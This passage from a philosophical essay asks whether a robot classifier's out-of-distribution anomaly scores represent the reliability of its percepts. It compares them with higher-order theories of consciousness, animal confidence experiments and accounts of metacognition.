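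Testing the gate on each kind of damage separately would help show whether its weights follow the camera's reliability or the oddness of the image. With extreme colour distortion alone, the camera still identified 73% of objects, and adding sonar didn't help. With extreme murkiness alone, the camera identified 47%, while the camera and sonar together identified 56%. If the gate relied on sonar for murky photographs but not for strangely coloured ones, its weights would be following the camera's reliability.

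### One formula, several contents

If the consumer-based account is right, a high Mahalanobis score has no general meaning. The same formula can produce a score that signals danger in one robot, assesses a label in another and means nothing in a third. Similarly, a red light on a kettle means that the water is heating, while one on a video camera means that it is recording.

Karen Neander's theory gives a different answer because it starts from the system that produces a perceptual state. On this theory, the state represents what that system was selected to respond to, and no system can have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. A frog that snaps at dark specks can't detect whether they are nutritious, so its state represents a small, dark, moving thing and not food.

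Neander proposed this for sensory and perceptual states in organisms, but a critic could extend it to the robot. The detector responds to whatever makes a feature vector unusual. It can't detect whether "bin" is correct, since a child in a cardboard costume and an empty box that looked identical would produce the same score. On this view, the score represents an unusual scene in all four robots, which differ only in how they use it. But the critic should then treat the classifier the same way. If it responds only to visible features, "child" may just mean "something that looks like a child", and labelling the dog in the raincoat "child" might no longer count as a mistake.

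Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu supports the critic's side. The kimu are imaginary creatures who were all colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. Those kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents a place without snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red, and points out that these kimu would willingly walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

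Millikan accepts the implication and replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, so a tortoise can represent food even though it cannot see that something is nutritious. Neander answers that, in mainstream theories of vision, animals represent the surface features of objects first and their useful properties later. A critic could likewise say that the switching robot's score represents oddness, and that a later state, which makes the robot disregard the label, represents the label as untrustworthy.

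The two sides therefore disagree about what goes wrong when the switching robot correctly labels a snow-covered dog but disregards the label because the anomaly score is high. On the consumer-based account the score is false, while on the producer-based account it is true and the fault is in the rule that connects it to the switch.

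## Must the score refer to the particular percept it evaluates?

Both accounts of the snow-covered dog assume that the robot's high score is about that dog or the label the classifier gave it, but the number alone doesn't identify either. Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), by contrast, requires the discriminator's output to include a symbol for the percept it evaluates.

### From signal to pointer to belief

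In Michel's account, a discriminator assesses whether activity in sensory neurons has an outside cause. Some activity never reaches the discriminator, because it is too weak or brief or because no direct connection carries it there. For the rest, the discriminator probably combines several cues. It may compare the activity with an estimate of the usual noise level, which can be wrong. It may also check whether the activity changes with the person's intentions, which would suggest that the person is generating it.

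Suppose the activity at an address called 101 represents a red dot. The discriminator then either outputs something like "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or marks the activity as the brain's own product. Here "101" is a pointer, a symbol that refers to where information is stored without copying it. In Michel's example, a computer keeps today's date at address 100, and a program that needs the date uses a pointer to look up whatever that address holds. The belief system likewise looks up 101 and finds the representation of a red dot, and the person comes to believe that they are seeing one. Without the pointer, the activity might still influence behaviour, but the person wouldn't consciously see the dot.

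A discriminator that uses pointers doesn't need its own version of everything that vision can represent. Closer to Truth's *higher order overview* explains that Ned Block contrasts this design with "double representation", in which a higher-order state codes the perceptual content again. The two designs make different predictions about the prefrontal cortex, where Lau locates the discriminator. According to Michel, activity there should reveal whether someone is conscious of a stimulus, but not necessarily which stimulus it is. *An embarrassment of richnesses* examines a rival view, on which prefrontal activity constitutes the content of visual experience and so should differ between red and green.

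Pointers also limit how far the two levels can disagree. Critics have long asked what higher-order theories imply about someone who sees one colour but represents themselves as seeing another. Lau and Brown's *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* takes up this problem. A discriminator with no second description of the colour can't make that mistake, but it can still use the wrong address or give the wrong verdict. A verdict can also go out of date, because a pointer refers to whatever the address currently holds. If the percept at 101 changes from a dog to a child just after the discriminator has checked it, "101 reflects the world" will apply to a percept the discriminator never checked.

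### Does a fuel gauge need a label?

Suppose an engineer rescales the robot's anomaly score to run from 0 to 1, and the dog in the raincoat gets 0.97. At best, this score matches the second half of the PRM discriminator's output, the verdict without the "101". Like "is late" with no train specified, "is unreliable" can't be correct or incorrect until something determines which percept it describes.

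This matters most when the robot has several percepts at once. If an ordinary child stands beside the dog in the raincoat and the robot labels both "child", a single score of 0.97 for the whole image doesn't show which label is wrong, so the robot has to distrust both or neither. Even the dog alone produces several percepts. The robot may be right that something 60 centimetres tall is moving to the left but wrong that it is a child.

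A defender of the score can reply that a car's fuel gauge has the same gap, since nothing on the dial names the tank. The reading is still about this car's tank because a wire connects the gauge to a sensor there, and because the driver uses the reading to decide when to fill that tank. This reply fits Fred Dretske's theory, which McIntyre sets out in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*. On that theory, a system represents a property if it has the function of indicating it, as a speedometer has the function of indicating speed. The robot's detector similarly takes in the classifier's current feature vector, and the switching robot uses the result to decide whether to keep or discard the current label. Wiring and timing could therefore make the score about this label without any symbol for it.

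The defender can add that pointers depend on wiring too. "101" refers to a particular memory cell only because the machine's circuits connect that address to that cell. A pointer adds the ability to refer to different states on different occasions. A gauge for one tank doesn't need this ability, but a car with two tanks and one needle needs a selector switch, and the driver has to know the switch's position.

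Timing can cause a similar failure. Suppose the classifier produces a label every tenth of a second and the detector takes two tenths to produce a score. Each score arrives two labels late, and the robot may discard the wrong label. The engineer can fix this by delaying the labels by two tenths of a second. If the detector's speed varies, no fixed delay will work, and the obvious remedy is to attach the image's number to each score as a simple pointer.

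So the fuel-gauge reply works for a robot that has one percept at a time and a detector that updates as fast as the percept changes, but most street scenes contain more than one object.

### One familiar object and one strange one

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) give the example of an image of a dog and a shark in the sea. Their network was trained to recognise dogs but not sharks. A conventional whole-image classifier focused on the dog and made its prediction with 52.9% confidence. Dai and colleagues then divided the network's features into "slots", each of which tends to capture one object or part. When they classified each slot separately and added up the logits, confidence fell to 20.8%.

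The lower confidence is a better warning, but it still doesn't identify the shark. The slot-based method checks whether a combination of objects occurred in the training images and outputs one score for the whole image. If the slots suggest a penguin and a camel, which never appeared together in training, the combination may be odd rather than either percept. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) notes that one verdict per image doesn't suit real settings where several objects need to be assessed separately.

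An object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, can give each box its own score. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, average the network's features inside the box, scale the result to a fixed length and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. They then rank this distance among those of familiar objects, so a value near 0 means hardly any familiar object is as unusual. A giraffe labelled "horse" with 0.96 confidence got 0.002, and a real horse got 0.92. With a detector trained on driving scenes, the method missed 24% and 14% of the unknown objects in two test collections, compared with about 80% for softmax.

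In the scene with the child and the dog, the box partly serves as a pointer, because it determines which label the switch discards. It also affects what counts as a high score, since a raw distance that is ordinary for one percept can be alarming for another. When Lee, Park and Kang used one scale for every box, a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar objects in driving scenes flagged from none to 37% of them, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Ranking each box only against similar boxes narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%.

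A box's score can still depend on the rest of the picture. To test this, Lee, Park and Kang placed boxes on empty background in both familiar and unfamiliar images. A score that depended only on objects would separate the two groups of boxes no better than chance, ranking 50% of pairs correctly. The figure was within six percentage points of 50% in three of their four comparisons, but 73.5% in the fourth. The background's influence makes the score less accurate but doesn't change which object it is about, just as a fuel gauge that reads too high on hills is still about the tank.

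A more serious problem for the reliability reading is that a box picks out part of an image, whereas PRM's pointer picks out a representation. The score doesn't depend on the predicted class, so the giraffe would have got 0.002 even if the detector had called it a cow. "The thing in this box is unusual" therefore fits the score at least as well as "the label on this box is unreliable". The difference would matter if the robot had a second classifier that labelled the same box "dog" while the first labelled it "child", because a score for the box wouldn't indicate which label to distrust.

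### When there is no percept to evaluate

Another limitation of scoring boxes is that an object without a box gets no score. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector that meets an unknown object may confidently give it a known class or ignore it. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) measured how often detectors miss unexpected obstacles on the road. A detector trained only on ordinary street objects found 142 of 557 obstacles, and VOS, a well-known method that trains a detector to score its own boxes, found 16. For the obstacles without boxes, there was no object percept for a score to refer to, and the absence of an alarm didn't mean that anything was reliable.

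Scoring every pixel avoids these silent failures, since even an object the system misses covers some pixels. It suits small things on the road, such as the boxes and debris in the driving benchmarks that *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses. But high pixel scores don't show how many objects there are or which pixels belong to the same object. UGainS, which groups uncertain pixels into objects, scored 8.1 out of 100 for locating road obstacles in a benchmark that Ilyas and colleagues used, while their best detector scored 57.6.

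Ilyas and colleagues got this result by using an image generator to add out-of-place objects to street scenes and then training the detector to label them as one extra class, "unknown object". That label clearly refers to one thing in the street, but it is hard to see why it would count as a metarepresentation. Precise reference supports the view that an anomaly score represents reliability only if the score refers to a percept.

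### What different higher-order theories require

Higher-order theories disagree about how much a higher-order state has to represent. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) compares three of them by the number of dimensions the state has. It has one dimension in the theory Fleming (2019) proposes in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, two in PRM, and more in the theory Richard Brown defends in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*. ("HOROR" stands for "higher-order representation of a representation".) The table adds the higher-order thought theory, which David Rosenthal (2026) describes in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*.

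| Theory | What the higher-order state represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order state space (Fleming) | The strength of the perceptual signal | "Something is there" |
| PRM (Michel) | The signal's strength and source, with a pointer to it | "101 reflects the world as it is right now" |
| HOROR (Brown) | Strength, source and the content of the percept | "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red" |
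| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | That one is in the first-order state | "I am seeing something red" |

A single number can do what Fleming's theory requires, because Fleming's awareness state is one: the probability that there is any perceptual content at all. If *x* is the sensory signal and *w* ranges over the possible percepts, then

P(present | *x*) ∝ P(present) × Σ P(*w* | present) P(*x* | *w*)

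The system adds up how well each possible percept would explain the signal, then compares the total with how well "nothing there" would explain it.

Fleming illustrates the theory with two stimuli, patterns tilted left and right, and two features. Typical readings are 7 and 3.5 for one tilt, 3.5 and 7 for the other, and 3.5 for both when there is no pattern, with a standard deviation of 1. If a pattern is present half the time and both tilts are equally common, a reading of 7 and 3.5 makes it 99.6% probable that a pattern is present and almost certain which way it tilts. A reading of 7 and 7 makes it 99.8% probable that a pattern is present, but the two tilts are equally likely, so any answer about the tilt would be a guess.

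Energy is the closest of the three anomaly scores to this number. Both add up the evidence for every option, and neither depends on which option the evidence favours. However, a high energy doesn't mean that nothing is there. The dog in the raincoat gets a high energy score, but the robot has no reason to doubt that something is in front of it.

Even on Fleming's theory, a single probability may not always be enough. People can report whether they saw the word, the number or anything at all, and one probability for the whole scene covers only the last of these. Fleming also considers a second dimension, which represents whether the person is in a position to see anything. Someone in a dark room might have identical activity in their early visual areas with their eyes open and with them closed, but they could have seen a faint flash only with their eyes open.

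For PRM, a number could serve as the verdict if it gave the probability that a signal reflects the world now. In a system with one percept at a time, the wiring could determine which percept the number is about. The standard anomaly scores don't measure this probability. If the engineer plays yesterday's recording of an ordinary dog into the classifier, the score will be as low as it was yesterday, even though the pavement is now empty. A PRM discriminator should reject the recording, much as it should reject a vivid memory.

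Brown's theory rules out a bare score more firmly. On this theory, the difference between consciously seeing red and consciously seeing green is entirely in the content of the higher-order state, so a score of 0.97 that could accompany either colour can't account for it. The fuel-gauge reply doesn't help, because it relies on a connection between the score and a first-order state, and Brown gives such connections no role in explaining experience. On this theory, someone could have the experience of red without being in the first-order state. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, calls theories of this kind non-relational.

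Rosenthal thinks a higher-order thought makes a state conscious. This thought is usually unconscious itself, and it can specify in fine detail how one is aware of the state. An anomaly score lacks this detail and doesn't represent the robot as the one having the percept. Even a perfect evaluation of the percept's reliability wouldn't make up for this, because Rosenthal considers higher-order awareness "plainly different from metacognition". People can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor states they are wholly unaware of. For example, when someone gives up on a problem and the solution occurs to them later, they must have been checking the steps unconsciously.

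### What does PRM's monitor tag?

PRM's pointer is meant to determine what the verdict is about, but the theory is less precise about this than the example of address 101 suggests. In a review of Lau's book *In Consciousness We Trust*, Ian Phillips and Simon Brown (2022) complain that it is unclear whether the monitor tags the activity of individual neurons, whole populations, one level of the visual hierarchy or the entire hierarchy. They also ask whether one decision sorts a signal into noise, perception, memory or imagination, or whether the brain makes several related decisions for different purposes.

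Whether a verdict of "unreliable" is true depends on what it refers to. When the robot mislabels the dog in the raincoat, its early layers may still represent the raincoat's edges accurately. The verdict would then be true of the label but false of the edges, and it is unclear what it would mean for the network as a whole.

The layer from which a detector takes its measurements doesn't settle whether its score refers to a particular percept. In one set of tests by Lee, Park and Kang, the same distance ranked 93% of pairs correctly when they measured it at the last layer before those specialised for the known classes, 65% at a later layer and 77% at the logits. These figures show where the evidence of novelty is clearest. A doctor takes a temperature under the tongue to assess the whole body, and a monitor could likewise take its evidence from one layer to evaluate a label that a later layer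 produces.

Lau's suggestion about how pointers work would narrow the options. As Phillips and Brown describe it, similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons in sensory areas, so a pointer could work like a hyperlink to a location in the space of possible sensory activity. Red and orange would have neighbouring addresses, which would give the monitor some information about how similar they are without representing either colour. A score of 0.97 carries no such information, since two very different percepts can get the same score. But Phillips and Brown note that the brain's smell areas lack this orderly spatial layout, so smells may need a different kind of pointer.

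### Is a tag enough to be higher-order?

Jonathan Birch, in the talk *Theories of consciousness*, argues that the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories has become too blurred to be of much use. One reason is that PRM's higher-order output is so thin: the discriminator only gives the percept a temporal index and marks it as reliable, without representing its content again. The other is that the global workspace theory, which usually counts as first-order, may also involve metacognition. It holds that a percept is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems, and Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith have argued that such a workspace needs a form of metacognition to work well. If both families of theory involve some evaluation of percepts, they can't be distinguished by whether they include a metarepresentation.

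Birch is probably right that the families overlap more than their names suggest, but an output with little content can still be a metarepresentation. Shea's criterion requires only that the target's content affect whether the metarepresentation is correct, not that the metarepresentation repeat that content. "101 reflects the world as it is right now" meets this criterion because its truth depends on what 101 represents.

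A first-order theorist could answer that a reliability tag might work like punctuation, making the belief system accept a percept without describing the percept. A question mark changes how a reader treats a sentence, but it doesn't describe the sentence and can't be true or false. Phillips and Brown report that, in Lau's theory, tagged percepts gain "assertoric force", a tendency to be believed.

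This account is incomplete if the tag can be wrong when the percept is right. Suppose someone hallucinates a red dot exactly where, by coincidence, there is a real one behind a screen. The percept is true, because there is a red dot there. But if the discriminator tags the signal as external, the tag is false, so it has its own correctness condition, which a question mark lacks. The robot's score would also have one if a high score for the correctly labelled snow-covered dog were a mistake about the label. If the score only makes the robot change sensors, without describing the label, it is closer to punctuation.

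## Are confidence signals in animals and people any better placed?

Brains also produce signals that track how likely an animal is to be right, and neuroscientists usually call them confidence. An animal can't describe its confidence in words, but an experimenter can let it decline questions and check whether it tends to decline the ones it would have got wrong.

### Monkeys that could decline to answer

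Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge whether a patch of dots was moving mostly left or right. They made the task harder by moving fewer of the dots together or by shortening the display, which lasted between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. After a delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. It received a drink if it was correct and only a short wait if it was wrong.

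On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at this "sure target" always earned a drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. While the dots were moving, the monkey couldn't know whether it would get this option, so it had to judge the direction every time.

Over about 150,000 trials, the monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. They could have done that by learning that weak motion earned fewer rewards, without assessing their own judgements. But when they turned the sure reward down, they were more accurate than on trials that didn't offer it. This was true at almost every strength and duration, and even when Kiani and Shadlen replayed the same dots. Something inside the monkey varied from one showing to the next, and its willingness to turn down the sure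 reward varied too. The delivery robot's anomaly score can't vary like this, because an undamaged network gives the same image the same score every time.

Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron fired faster as evidence built up for the target it covered, and more slowly as evidence built up for the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, the average firing rate was in between, even before the sure target appeared. The rates varied too little for this average to come from a mixture of fast and slow trials. After subtracting a neuron's usual response to each kind of motion, the remaining random fluctuations in its firing still helped predict whether the monkey would take the sure reward.

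A simple model explains these results. The brain keeps a running total of evidence, *v*, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The sign of *v* determines the answer. If *C*ᵢ ranges over the possible strengths of motion, the log odds that the dots moved right are

log [ Σᵢ *p*(*v* | right, *C*ᵢ) *P*(*C*ᵢ) / Σᵢ *p*(*v* | left, *C*ᵢ) *P*(*C*ᵢ) ]

These odds also depend on how long the total took to build up, because slow growth usually means weak motion. Suppose strong motion adds an average of 4 units of evidence a second and weak motion adds 1, the variance grows by 1 each second, and both strengths are equally common. If the total has reached 1 after 0.1 seconds, "right" has a 99% chance of being correct. If it has only reached 1 after 0.9 seconds, the chance is 88%. (The full model also has a limit at which the evidence stops accumulating,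 which this example leaves out.)

In the model, the monkey takes the sure reward when its chance of being correct falls below some level. Kiani and Shadlen fitted three parameters to how often the monkeys chose the sure reward and to their accuracy on trials where it wasn't offered. The model then accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy on trials where the monkeys turned the sure reward down, data that hadn't been used for fitting.

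Other work, in monkeys and artificial networks, supports the link between decisions and confidence. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, and found that LIP neurons carried information about whether the choice was correct shortly before the monkey reported its choice. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, an artificial network that learned from rewards, with a sure option available, used a single variable for both its decision and its confidence.

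Kiani and Shadlen concluded that their mechanism "removes the need to resort to metacognitive explanations". On their account, a monkey can learn to associate certain firing rates and elapsed times with a poor chance of reward. They left open whether an animal that consciously feels uncertain bases the feeling on signals like these.

### Being uncertain and representing one's uncertainty

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued for first-order explanations of many such experiments. An early version relied on beliefs and desires that come in degrees. Suppose a monkey believes to degree 0.6 that the dots moved right. Looking right is then worth 0.6 of a full drink on average, and the sure target is worth 0.8, so the monkey takes the sure target. It can make this choice with a weak belief about the dots and no belief about that belief.

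Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, add an account of how an animal might make this comparison. The animal imagines each action, anticipates the result and finds the action unattractive if it will probably fail. They insist that a metacognitive process has to be about another mental process, and that controlling or monitoring one isn't enough. For example, the brain keeps checking things outside the focus of attention in case they matter, but it assesses whether something glimpsed in the grass is important, not whether the glimpse is.

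Two findings support their view. In early experiments, macaques declined hard questions but capuchin monkeys didn't, and some researchers took this to show that only macaques were metacognitive. Carruthers suspected that capuchins simply mind risk less. In the original task, a guess had a 50% chance of reward. When researchers offered six alternatives, which cut those odds to less than 20%, capuchins began to decline too.

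The other finding concerns people. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers predicted that people who have difficulty representing mental states would still decline questions sensibly but would judge their own uncertainty less well. Carruthers and Williams later ran an experiment with colleagues on autistic and non-autistic adults. The two groups did equally well on a task modelled on the animal experiments, but the autistic group was worse at rating its confidence in words. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

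This is some evidence against the view that declining a question and reporting confidence draw on the same ability. But it doesn't show that declining is first-order, since people might have two separate metacognitive abilities. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge this possibility but see little reason to accept it.

If a monkey chooses by comparing the rewards it expects from each target, accurate probabilities about the targets explain its success, and nothing has to represent its answer as wrong. This holds even though declining benefits the monkey only when its answer would have been wrong, which was the argument for a metarepresentation in the abstaining classifier. The same explanation works for a classifier that abstains when its highest softmax probability is low, since 0.6 can serve as the probability that there is a dog ahead. It doesn't work for a Mahalanobis score, which isn't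 a probability of anything in the street.

Carruthers has since accepted that many animals have at least one simple kind of metacognition. They appear to have a signal whose size represents how much mental effort a task is taking, and they use it to decide whether to continue. Like an anomaly score, this signal is a single quantity. But the signal would be just as accurate if the effort were producing nonsense. It therefore doesn't meet Shea's criterion, which requires the content of another representation to affect whether the signal is correct.

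### Metacognition without metarepresentation

Joëlle Proust thinks that monkeys and young children are metacognitive in these tasks, but that metacognition doesn't require metarepresentation. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust 2019) defines metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. Unlike metarepresentation as Proust defines it, these abilities don't require concepts such as belief or knowledge.

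Monitoring without such concepts is "procedural". It relies on what the psychologist Asher Koriat calls "vehicle information", such as how long an answer takes to come to mind and how many alternatives come with it. These cues are usually unconscious, but they produce a feeling of knowing or uncertainty that guides the decision. The brain can learn which cues to trust by comparing its present confidence with a running average of the confidence it has learned to expect from past outcomes. The difference is a confidence prediction error, which resembles a reward prediction error except that the feedback is internal.

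Proust names several properties that separate the two abilities. One is causal contiguity, a direct causal connection between a metacognitive evaluation and the process it evaluates. People can represent a friend's memory as unreliable, but they can't have a feeling of knowing about it. Another is a limited kind of reflexivity, which *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* describes as a system monitoring its own internal feedback through quantitative cues. Unlike such monitoring, metarepresentations can be nested without limit, as in "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann is lying", and can combine with almost any other belief in reasoning.

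On these criteria, the robot's detector is much closer to procedural metacognition than to metarepresentation. It is directly connected to the classifier and uses a quantitative cue, but its score can't be nested or combined freely with other information.

Experiments with children support the distinction. In one that Proust describes, children aged about three and a half learned which animal went with which object, then chose from four possible answers. Their confidence ratings, on a scale of five smiley faces, were no higher for the pairs they remembered, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. In another experiment, three-year-olds skipped questions adaptively, and their skill at this was unrelated to how well they understood that other people can have false beliefs.

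Carruthers could accept these results, because they resemble the findings from adults. Proust traces part of the disagreement to how each side defines "metacognition". Their agreement matters more for the robot. Both hold that an animal can decline questions sensibly without representing its own states as mental states.

Shea's criterion doesn't require concepts, but Proust gives a reason to think procedural evaluations would fail it too: they "bear on first-order states" but "do not refer to them". The monitoring uses cues from the vehicle of the first-order state, not its content.

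But a judgement can rely on one thing and be about another. A bank clerk may detect forged notes by the feel of the paper, yet the verdict "forged" is false if the note is genuine, however odd the paper feels. Likewise, a feeling of knowing may come from the speed of recall, but it seems mistaken when the recalled answer is wrong. If so, whether the feeling is correct depends on the content of the answer, even though the brain never checked that content. An anomaly score's reliance on activations therefore neither rules out nor establishes that the score represents something about the percept.

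### A probability about the street or about the percept

Nicholas Shea and Chris Frith define confidence as a representation of the probability that another representation is correct. By this definition, any state of confidence is a metarepresentation. It doesn't follow that LIP neurons carry a metarepresentation, because a critic can deny that their firing is confidence in this sense.

The philosopher John Morrison's view that perception itself assigns probabilities makes such a denial plausible. On this view, when someone sees a figure approaching through mist, the experience presents it as probably a particular friend, and the probability rises as the figure comes closer. The viewer doesn't first see a definite friend and then judge the perception doubtful. Graded confidence would then be part of first-order content.

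The chance that the dots moved right equals the chance that the percept "right" is correct, as with the softmax probability of "child". Opting out will therefore not show which of the two a confidence signal represents, even over many trials.

The quality of a perceptual signal is different from both the probability that an object is present and the probability that its label is correct. Suppose a bin has stood on the same corner every day for a year, and a robot arrives with a fogged lens. The image is almost useless, but the robot combines it with past experience and gives "bin" a probability of 0.95. That is a sensible estimate for both probabilities. If another part of the robot represents the current visual signal as a poor guide to what is there, that representation can also be correct, but its correctness condition differs from that of any probability about the bin.

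### How a brain might estimate its own noise

Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that brains have states of this kind. On their account, the brain makes two inferences. In the first, it combines current evidence with expectations to estimate what is in the world. In the second, it estimates how uncertain the result of the first one is:

*P*(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ *P*(estimate | uncertainty) × *P*(uncertainty)

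The "estimate" is a momentary, imperfect measurement of the noise in a first-order representation. The last term is what the brain has learned about how noisy such representations usually are. The product is the brain's overall assessment of its uncertainty, which it can use to report confidence. Peters and Azimi Asrari call these components likelihood-like, prior-like and posterior-like, after the parts of Bayes' rule, and treat all three as higher-order representations.

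Suppose the robot had a monitor like this, and its momentary measurement was "noisy" 80% of the time when the camera's signal was noisy and 20% of the time when it wasn't. In clear weather, when only 10% of signals are noisy, a "noisy" measurement would mean a 31% chance that the signal was noisy. In fog, when 60% of signals are noisy, the same measurement would mean an 86% chance. A monitor that had learned its expectations in clear weather would therefore treat too many signals as reliable in fog, even if its measurements were just as accurate.

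Peters and Azimi Asrari argue that a brain needs a benchmark of this kind even if it doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Without one, it couldn't tell whether its current uncertainty was large or small by its own standards.

Evidence for the components is still limited because most researchers have studied only the final confidence reports. Researchers can use brain scans to estimate how uncertain the visual cortex is about the tilt of a pattern, and people's judgements vary more when this uncertainty is higher. Peters and Azimi Asrari point out that this shows only that the uncertainty affects decisions, which it would do whether or not anything in the brain represented it. They also warn that noise in the scanner's measurements of brain activity isn't the same as noise in what the activity represents. This is the distinction between a vehicle and its content, and it will matter for the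 Mahalanobis score.

Peters and Azimi Asrari's own evidence for learned expectations comes from an experiment in which people tried to move their brain activity towards a target pattern. Nobody told them the pattern, and they saw only a circle that showed how close they were. Peters and Azimi Asrari trained a model to remove noise from the recorded activity, on the theory that the participants' brains were doing something similar. The expectations about noise that the model learned captured some of the differences in how well individuals did the task. This result is suggestive, but a model can match behaviour without working as the brain does.

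If brains do estimate their own noise, that estimate is a stronger candidate for a metarepresentation than the firing of LIP neurons. Any error in a direct readout of accumulated evidence is already an error about the dots, whereas an estimate of noise can be right or wrong whether or not the percept is correct. A mistaken estimate also explains why someone trusts a percept too much, which a description of the scene doesn't.

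### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

There is some evidence that brains misjudge their own noise. Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012), in *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, briefly showed people a small bar and asked whether it tilted left or right. Each person pressed one of four buttons to report both the tilt and whether their confidence was high or low. A tenth of a second after the bar appeared, a magnetic pulse stimulated either the visual cortex or, as a control, the top of the head. The pulses were too weak to make anyone see flashes, and nobody noticed a difference between the two conditions.

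Pulses to the visual cortex reduced accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and all six people in the analysis got worse. Yet five of them became more confident, and the sixth person's confidence didn't change.

The best-fitting of the five models that Rahnev and colleagues compared explains this by adding noise while keeping the limits for high confidence fixed. Suppose a right-tilted bar produces a signal that averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 1. A person who answers "right" if the signal is above 0, and has high confidence if it is above 1.5 or below −1.5, will be correct 77.3% of the time and highly confident 23.9% of the time. In the model, stimulation increased the standard deviation by about 12%. In the example, that change lowers accuracy to 74.8% but raises high confidence to 27.4%, because noisier signals land beyond the fixed limits more often. If the brain had registered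 the extra noise, it would have moved the limits further from 0.

With only six people, the size of the effect is uncertain. The extra confidence was 8.6 percentage points in the first pair of blocks, then 2.1 and 3.6 in the next two. The drop may reflect people learning a new noise level, or it may be chance. Stronger pulses have lowered both accuracy and the sense of having seen something, perhaps because people notice a large loss and adjust.

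Peters and Azimi Asrari describe a similar account of peripheral vision. People can be more or less sure of what they see away from the centre of their gaze than their accuracy justifies. Winter and Peters found that simple errors in how much uncertainty the visual system expects at different distances from the centre could explain both these mismatches and how they changed when people shifted their attention.

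In blindsight, confidence seems to err in the other direction. On one account, damage weakens the signals, but the brain keeps a standard that suits healthy vision. Suppose a normal stimulus produces signals that average 3, empty space produces signals that average 0, both have a standard deviation of 1, and a person reports seeing something whenever the signal is above 2. They will report a normal stimulus 84% of the time. If damage reduces the average signal to 0.5, they will report it only 7% of the time. But if they compare the signals from two moments to decide which contained the stimulus, they will be right 64% of the time. Another account holds that an unconscious pathway around the damaged area guides the guesses. Rahnev and colleagues found that a single pathway explained their own data better, but they don't dispute that two-pathway explanations may apply elsewhere.

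None of these mismatches proves that the brain represents its own noise. A fixed limit of 1.5 suits a certain amount of noise, but it needn't represent that amount. The limit in Rahnev and colleagues' model could be a direct readout with a threshold. The threshold on the robot's anomaly score would also stay the same if someone added noise to the camera.

A first-order theorist can also explain the excess confidence. With a signal of 1.5, the probability that the bar tilts right is 0.905 at the original noise level but only 0.857 with the extra noise. A perceptual system that hadn't adjusted to the extra noise would still assign a probability of 0.905 to the bar tilting right, which is a mistake about the world. But the system still needs a value for the noise to get from the signal to a probability. If it stores that value separately, and can revise it after finding that its percepts are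 less accurate than expected, the stored value looks like a representation of how accurate its percepts are.

Experimenters could look for such revision by keeping the added noise constant for a long time and checking whether confidence gradually falls to match accuracy. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, silencing part of a motion area with light biased monkeys' judgements and confidence, but only temporarily. This hints that brains can adapt to this kind of interference, but it doesn't show whether the monkeys revised an estimate of noise or recovered in some other way.

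### Does a Mahalanobis detector have a model of noise?

The Mahalanobis detector's stored class averages and *S*, the matrix that records variation around them, look like a learned expectation. These statistics are separate from the classifier and can be wrong when the classifier's label is right. They play the same role in the robot that learned expectations play in Peters and Azimi Asrari's proposal.

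But *S* mostly describes how dogs differ from other dogs, children from other children, and bins from other bins. *S* is large even though the network itself adds no noise, because dogs come in many shapes and colours. Camera noise in the training images also contributes to *S*, and the detector can't separate it from these differences. If differences between dogs contribute 9 to the variance of a feature and camera noise contributes 1, *S* stores 10, as it would if each contributed 5.

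The detector also doesn't measure the current noise. It calculates one distance from one feature vector, and that distance may be large because the scene is strange, the camera is noisy or the network has a fault. The standard version uses the same covariance matrix for all classes and conditions, so it can't adjust for greater noise in fog or at the edge of the image.

Even if *S* recorded only noise, that noise would be in the activations, and some of it has no effect on the label. To represent how unreliable a label is, the detector would need information about how changes in the features affect the label's accuracy. The stored statistics are therefore an expectation about vehicles. They give the Mahalanobis score one part of a noise monitor, but do not yet make it represent anything about the percept.

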